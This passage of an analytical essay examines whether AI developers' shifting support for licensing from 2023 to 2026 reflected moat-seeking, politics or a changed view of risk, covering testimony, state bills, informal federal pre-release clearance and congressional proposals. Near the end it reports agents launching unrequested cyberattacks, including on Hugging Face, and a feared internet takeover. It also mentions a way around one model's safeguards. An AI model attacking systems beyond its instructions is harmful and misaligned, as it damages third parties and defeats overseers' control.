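| Microsoft | Protection for its OpenAI investment; more demand for licensed data centers | Delays to the same models; fewer open-weight models to host |
| Meta | Delays to OpenAI and Google | A possible end to publishing its most capable models |
| Andreessen's firm | Higher value for its OpenAI shares | Expense and delay for startups it funded |
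| Gurley's firm | Little | Less choice of models for companies such as LangChain |
| Ng's AI Fund | Little | More expensive models for the companies it starts |

Like Altman, the critics held their views before they had the interests that people now hold against them. Ng said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called the idea that AI was a huge danger "farfetched", according to a reporter's message in the Musk archive. LeCun co-wrote an article in 2019 that dismissed the fear of machines seizing power. Zuckerberg and LeCun made these statements years before Meta released LLaMA in 2023. The critics' early statements should count in their favor if Altman's blog posts count in his.

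Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both became much more worried about AI around the beginning of 2023, just when OpenAI's commercial interest was growing fastest. Unlike OpenAI, neither had a frontier model to sell. Hinton left Google that May. He had invested in Cohere, a smaller developer that strict licensing might have hurt. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, signed the March open letter asking for a six-month pause, which would have stopped the leading companies first.

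A simple explanation for their change of mind is that the models had become much better. The same improvement that gave OpenAI a product also gave independent scientists a reason to worry.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI might soon speed up its own development so much that no one could understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

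They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who by then worked at his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Willison reported that the number later reached 1,324.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that critics also made the moat accusation against the letter it covered, and called it "a charge, not a proven motive". Employees of AI companies commonly receive part of their pay in shares, so many signatories would gain from anything that protected their employers. Whether this gave them a reason to support or oppose a slowdown depended on whether it would also bind the companies trailing the leaders, which nobody had decided.

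Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore not a revolt of employees against their bosses, and signing it took little courage for most people at those two companies.

Some of the signatures are better evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list from the first day that shows 267 anonymous signatories, almost a quarter of the total, who could not have been seeking public credit. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zhao was contradicting his chief executive in public, so he probably did not sign to help the company's share price.

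Days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed a letter in favor of open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run those models, so its signature needs the same scrutiny as Anthropic's. Scott (2026) argued in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the two letters pointed toward the same future.

### What would count as direct evidence

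An interest is a reason to check what someone says. It cannot show that they are wrong, because people with something to gain often tell the truth. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a company which profits from it would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. After hearing the company make the claim, the chance that it is true is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

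If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and someone with nothing to gain would make it 90% of the time when it was true but only 20% of the time when it was false, hearing it from them would raise the chance to 82%. The company's interest makes its word much weaker evidence, but does not push the chance below 50%. Finding out whether AI is dangerous takes evidence that does not depend on who is speaking, such as tests of what a model can do. LeCun's claim that open models make people safer also needs evidence that does not depend on the speaker.

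Motives are hard to test, and the best evidence would be a private document about the decision to ask for licensing. Evidence for the accusation could be a draft of Altman's testimony in which his staff compared thresholds according to which competitors each would cover, a board paper that listed having fewer open-weight rivals as a benefit, or an instruction to lobbyists to seek stricter terms in private than the company requested in public. A message showing that executives expected licensing to lose OpenAI business, and decided to ask for it anyway, would be equally good evidence against the accusation.

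To carry much weight, such a document should come from someone who took part in the decision and had no reason to impress the reader. The Microsoft memo shows how much money was at stake, but nothing reported from it explains why the company wanted licenses. Altman's 2015 emails come closer, but they were about a laboratory that did not yet exist, and his motives may have changed by 2023.

The techyes list of trial exhibits, which runs to May 1, 2026, includes nothing about the 2023 licensing proposal. The closest exhibit in date is a text exchange from May 2023, the month of the hearing, in which Musk arranged for his lawyer to inspect documents about OpenAI's structure and Microsoft's rights. This absence means little, because the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, and neither side had much reason to search the company's files for its thoughts on competition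 and licenses.

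## Whether developers still wanted licensing when governments took it up

If the leading developers asked for licensing only to shut out rivals, their support should have faded once a government proposed rules that would bind their own products. Governments began proposing such rules in 2023, and by the summer of 2026 American officials were in practice clearing frontier models before release. OpenAI changed its position the most. It proposed licenses in 2023, opposed a milder California bill in 2024, told the Senate in 2025 that prior approval would be disastrous, and called for strong outside control again in 2026.

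### Brussels and the Senate in 2023

The European Union was already drafting its AI Act when Altman testified. The draft required companies to check "high-risk" AI systems against its rules before selling them, and it set penalties for violations. Companies could usually do the check themselves, so this was a testing duty rather than a license.

On June 20, 2023, Time magazine reported on documents it had obtained from the European Commission. The documents showed that in 2022 OpenAI had lobbied officials to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk class. The company argued that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 largely took this approach and gave foundation models a shorter list of duties.

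OpenAI wrote its lobbying paper before it released ChatGPT, but it seems to have still had concerns about the EU's AI Act after Altman testified. Eight days after the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the act. He was worried that GPT-4 would count as high-risk. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Altman wanted both governments to spare GPT-4, as one would expect if the moat accusation were true. But the rule OpenAI feared would also have covered general-purpose models from startups and open-source groups, which could less easily afford lawyers. A company that wanted a moat could have let the draft pass and left its smaller rivals to struggle with it. OpenAI's lobbying looks more like an ordinary dislike of regulation, which Google and Facebook also showed when they lobbied against the EU's privacy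 law.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework in September 2023. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Licensed developers would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The senators also wanted people to be able to sue over harm from AI. They would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

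The framework therefore covered a model that OpenAI had asked to exempt and Microsoft was selling, but Microsoft endorsed the framework anyway. In his testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), told the senators that the company supported a licensing regime under an independent body. He also thought Congress should replace Section 230 with an approach better suited to AI.

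Smith's endorsement of the framework is the clearest case from 2023 of a developer accepting a license for a product already on sale. But it committed Microsoft to fairly little, because the framework was only an outline and a long way from becoming law. Smith noted that a "large variety of hugely important details" remained to be worked out, and Microsoft could still contest those. He also repeated Microsoft's request for licensed data centers, which the company was well placed to supply.

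OpenAI and Anthropic did not testify at that hearing, and neither seems to have publicly endorsed or opposed the framework. Altman was already becoming less eager for regulation. In June 2023, OpenAI had asked for licenses for "future generations" of models without suggesting that the first few should be exempt. That November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco, Altman said heavy regulation was probably unnecessary for the next couple of generations.

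### California's bill and the turn to disclosure

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill was aimed at models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Its final text did not require a license, and developers did not need official approval to release a model. They did have to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, be able to shut their models down, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could sue developers for violations.

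Altman had told the Senate that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, as it would have under SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill, writing to its sponsor that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, said California should probably pass it.

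Anthropic took a middle position on California's SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed state division for frontier models and most of the state's power to act before harm occurred, arguing that officials might be wrong about which precautions worked. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

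Preferring federal law is reasonable, since fifty states could write fifty sets of rules, and it fits what OpenAI had asked for in 2023. But if OpenAI opposed SB 1047 only for this reason, it should have welcomed a similar federal rule, and Altman could have asked for one eight months later.

Anthropic had also retreated. In July 2023, Amodei wanted models to pass a series of tests before release. A year later, his company asked California to drop most of the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm occurred, the part of the bill closest to a license.

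Later state bills were less demanding. Partly because of the fight over SB 1047, state legislators shifted from liability toward transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The most important new bills, in California, New York and Michigan, would have required large developers to publish their safety and security plans.

New York's RAISE Act also barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that Anthropic's Jack Clark thought some of the bill's definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill was "a real risk to smaller companies". A company that wanted a moat would have had no reason to object to that risk. But large companies can also find it convenient to object on behalf of small ones, and the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing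 power for frontier models.

In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. He wanted a national transparency standard instead, which would have required developers to publish how they test their models but not to wait for permission. By then neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was calling for licensing.

### Altman's testimony of May 2025

Altman told Senator Kennedy in 2023 that he would create a licensing agency. On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*.

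Altman's main argument was about competition. He said that if American companies could not build the products people wanted, people would use a better product from somebody who was not "stymied in the same way". Senator Brian Schatz said that nobody in the room was proposing European-style approval in advance, and asked whether companies could regulate themselves. Altman said no, and that "some policy is good", but added that as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy would go too far. When the witnesses discussed having NIST set standards for AI, he said only that "it would be helpful".

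He had given Senator Welch a similar warning about China in 2023, but he thought then that a high threshold could limit the damage. Judging by press accounts, in 2025 he rejected prior approval without repeating his earlier view that a few models should need it and most should not.

The 2025 hearing was also very different from the one in 2023. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described friendly senators who mostly wanted to know how to beat China. She noted that Altman had mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023 but hardly at all in 2025. Brad Smith, who had endorsed the senators' licensing framework, sat beside Altman and stressed how close the race with China was.

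OpenAI's staff had also changed. By the summer of 2024, Goldman reported, half of those who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, and by the time of the hearing almost 20% of the company worked in sales. Miles Brundage, who had co-written "Frontier AI Regulation", left in October 2024. A company's policy can change when the people most worried about a danger leave, even if nobody has changed their mind. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because Altman gave both testimonies.

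The strongest evidence for the accusers is that Altman rejected licensing at about the time the license he had asked for would have begun to bind OpenAI. OpenAI's 2023 proposal had exempted GPT-4, but by May 2025 the company was selling much more capable models. In February, OpenAI had warned in a safety report on a research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Help with biological agents was one of the two capabilities Altman had named to Senator Ossoff.

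### How Washington came to clear models before release

President Trump had promised to deregulate AI, and his administration spent months dismissing warnings about its risks to national security. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), that changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026.

In June, after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on another Anthropic model, Fable 5, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models and imposed export controls that led it to withdraw them entirely, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that the White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI agreed to release it in stages.

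By July both companies had received an informal go-ahead from the government before releasing their latest models widely. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* described export-control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed. The process was officially voluntary, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6. But a company that had just seen a competitor lose two models in an afternoon was unlikely to ignore a request to wait.

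This affected releases much as a license would, but developers lacked most of the protections that license applicants normally have. A drug company knows what it must submit to the FDA and how long the agency has to respond. In June 2026 AI developers had no published standard to meet, no deadline for a decision and no clear way to appeal. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios that things felt "very ad hoc".

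The government was also short of people who could judge the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests them, had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress estimated that the office needed $84 million a year to carry out the administration's own AI plan, Axios reported. An office with so little money has to rely on what companies tell it, which makes regulatory capture easier whatever the companies intend.

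Fourteen months after calling prior approval disastrous, Altman described OpenAI's negotiations with the government as "a very productive process". He had little freedom to criticize officials who might soon examine his next model, so his praise is poor evidence that he had come to favor approval. OpenAI did, however, accept it without a public fight.

### The three plans of summer 2026

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI that summer, within about five weeks of each other. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. They also wanted an organization to set standards, certify companies that met them and limit access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much of this power the US government should hold.

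| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body used as a model | Federal Aviation Administration | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who certifies | A federal agency, drawing on outside tests | A body that the industry pays for and the government oversees | An international forum led by the United States |
| Power over a release | Can block it from the first day | Voluntary reviews at first, which could become a condition of market access | Can withhold access to frontier models and markets |

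The plan closest to a license was Amodei's, set out in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios reported that he wanted mandatory tests and audits, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's deployment if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. Shortly after he published the plan, officials made Anthropic withdraw its models.

A power to block models is still somewhat weaker than a licensing requirement, because an agency with too few staff to review every model in time would let some through by default.

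Hassabis had not wanted a new AI regulator in 2023, and his plan started gently. But its model was FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, and a firm generally cannot trade for the public without joining it. If companies had to pass an AI body's reviews to enter the market, that body would in effect issue licenses too, and the companies it licensed would fund it. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all welcomed the plan. Competitors may agree on a plan because it is good, or because they expect to get along with the body that would oversee them.

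Altman returned to his 2023 proposal for an international AI body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum he proposed would certify countries as well as companies. Because it would depend on governments joining, it would probably take longer to set up than an American agency, and OpenAI would not be subject to it in the meantime.

All three men wanted licensing to cover only a small class of frontier models that could cause catastrophic harm. In 2023 it was unsettled where to draw that line and who would move it later. OpenAI published a fuller framework in June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's, but still did not settle the question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had described preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, in far more detail than the thresholds, the methods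 of measurement or the institutions that would assess models. OpenAI would have benefited from preemption as soon as the law passed, because the state rules would have ended immediately, while the federal duties meant to replace them could not have taken effect until someone built the tests.

Neither Axios nor The Next Web described a separate rule for open-weight models in any of the plans, so the effect on those models would depend largely on enforcement. Amodei's agency could stop a developer from publishing weights but could not undo a release once people had copied them, so its officials would have reason to be stricter with open-weight models before release. A developer could ignore Hassabis's reviews as long as they were voluntary. Altman's threat to withhold markets would have less effect on a developer that gives its model away, though member countries could forbid their own companies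 to use it.

Amodei's plan may therefore have been the hardest on both open-weight models and Anthropic. He later said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models, which suggests that he saw the problem, but he would have had to explain how to do that.

### From September to the bills in Congress

On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a slowdown in three steps. First, each company would bring in outside evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic adopted the first step immediately and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same.

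On September 15, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The previous weekend, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

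OpenAI had treated audits differently in the states. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A company might honestly want one national audit instead of several state ones, but no national audit existed in September 2026, so a state that gave up its own would have had none.

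Politicians were slow to take up the companies' requests. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that other senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and congressional leaders were in no hurry. Instead, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29.

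Amodei and Altman both asked for more on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, tests, audits and evaluators inside companies. He also wanted a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development. Under one version, described in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. The government might be able to block a model's training as well as its release, a power OpenAI had suggested in 2023 when it proposed licenses to create models.

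In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. This would be a license only if a government could examine the proof and reject it, since developers who judged their own proof would only be making a promise.

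By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
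| Permission to release | Every advanced model needs approval | No general approval and no binding federal safety standards | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Other powers | | | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for unintended actions by a model |

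The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman requested in May 2023. Hashim and colleagues called it a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

None of the leading developers appears to have endorsed or opposed the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI draft by name by December 5. OpenAI's support for audits concerned the original FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* attributed that bill to Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force, and OpenAI had put much work into preemption, so OpenAI's response to it will be more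 informative than its support for the original.

Amodei's stated principles come closest to the SAFE AI draft, which also includes evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of progress. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that passage at length. Amodei also wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. This partly answers the critic Erick Erickson, who had complained that the September essay ignored liability.

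Anthropic and the sponsors may still disagree about liability. Amodei wanted companies to pay when they failed to take reasonable care, with liability divided according to fault. The SAFE AI draft would hold a developer liable for unintended actions its model takes against other people, possibly even when the developer had been careful. If Anthropic supports everything in the bill except that provision, its critics will have a valid argument.

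### Moat-seeking, politics or a changed view of the risk

Three explanations could account for developers turning away from licensing by 2025 and back toward it in 2026: they wanted a moat all along, they were sincerely concerned but changed their position for political reasons, or they revised their estimate of the danger.

*Moat-seeking* explains why OpenAI wanted to exempt the models it was selling, opposed SB 1047, and rejected prior approval when the license it had proposed would have begun to apply to its own products. It does not easily explain the timing of the reversal. Altman rejected prior approval in spring 2025, after DeepSeek had released a free model in January that was about four months behind the best closed ones. At that point, a barrier against open-weight competitors was more valuable to OpenAI than ever.

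An accuser could answer that an American license would not have stopped DeepSeek, because it trained its models in China. OpenAI did seek other protection in March 2025, when it told the White House that the Chinese state controlled DeepSeek and recommended restrictions on Chinese models in the United States and allied countries. So OpenAI may have dropped licensing because it would not have protected the company from DeepSeek. But this explanation makes the accusation harder to test, because a company could then be accused of seeking protection whether it supported licensing or opposed it.

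The moat explanation is weakest for Anthropic in 2026. Within weeks of Amodei's request for a government power to block models, officials used such a power against Anthropic, and he went on to ask for more. VandeHei and Allen report that he also confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also have been a serious disadvantage for Anthropic. By Sebastian Raschka's count in December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind a closed one. If the wait delayed Anthropic's next model by the same amount and did not slow open-weight developers, it would use up between 65% and 97% of that lead. Amodei also asked for tighter export controls on chips, which would hold back his Chinese competitors, and an accuser can fairly point to that. David Sacks thought the plan's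 fixed costs would crush companies with many small custom models, but that would be true only if the law covered such models.

Companies also had a commercial reason to want a law in 2026 that had nothing to do with rivals. They already needed the government's goodwill to release a model, and a law could make its decisions more predictable. Suppose that a license review always takes *d* weeks, while under the improvised system a company has a probability *p* of losing *w* weeks to a sudden intervention. The company prefers the license when

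*d* < *p* × *w*.

If the review takes 4 weeks and an intervention sets a developer back 12 weeks, the license loses less time on average whenever the chance of an intervention is above one in three. Officials had just intervened against the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the chance must have looked high. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Calls for a licensing law in 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of concern about safety than the same calls would have been when companies could release whatever they liked. But a wish for predictability does not explain why Amodei would ask for a speed limit.

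Politics explains the timing of Altman's statements quite well. He asked for licensing before a worried Senate in 2023 and warned against it before one preoccupied with China in 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the same change in governments, which went from planning safety rules and summits to worrying about overregulation. An executive who sincerely wanted licensing might reasonably stop asking for it once it was out of reach, and save his influence for more achievable goals.

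But Altman didn't just stop asking for licensing; he called requiring approval disastrous. If he still thought the most powerful models should need a license, he could have kept quiet or asked for registration instead. Politics also doesn't explain what OpenAI did where regulation was popular. The European Parliament was eager to regulate in 2023, as was California's legislature in 2024, yet OpenAI worked to weaken the European law and defeat the California bill.

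Politics also doesn't explain why Anthropic behaved differently in the same climate. Amodei fought the proposed ban on state laws in 2025, when the administration and much of his industry supported it. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his plan still met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" in December 2026.

Amodei's own explanation for 2026 was that his estimate of the risk had changed. In his September essay, he pointed out that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement that summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI paused parts of its development after the attacks.

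This explains why so many people moved in the same direction at once, including Hassabis, who had never asked for a license, and more than a thousand employees who signed the July letter. It also explains why Amodei wanted only transparency in 2025 but wanted officials to be able to block models a year later. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That is slightly inconsistent with his Senate testimony in July 2023 that strict tests might have to slow AI development substantially.

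A changed estimate of AI's danger does much less to explain OpenAI's reversal in 2025. The company expressed growing concern about biological weapons in its own reports that year, which should have made a license tied to danger more attractive. Altman said he had become more afraid of bad regulation, which is a change of mind about governments, not AI. He may have meant it, since anyone who watched Congress for two years could have lost some faith in a new agency, but he did not say what experience had changed his mind. Alarm about AI also does not explain why OpenAI opposed compulsory audits in Massachusetts in the same period that it came to support them in Washington.
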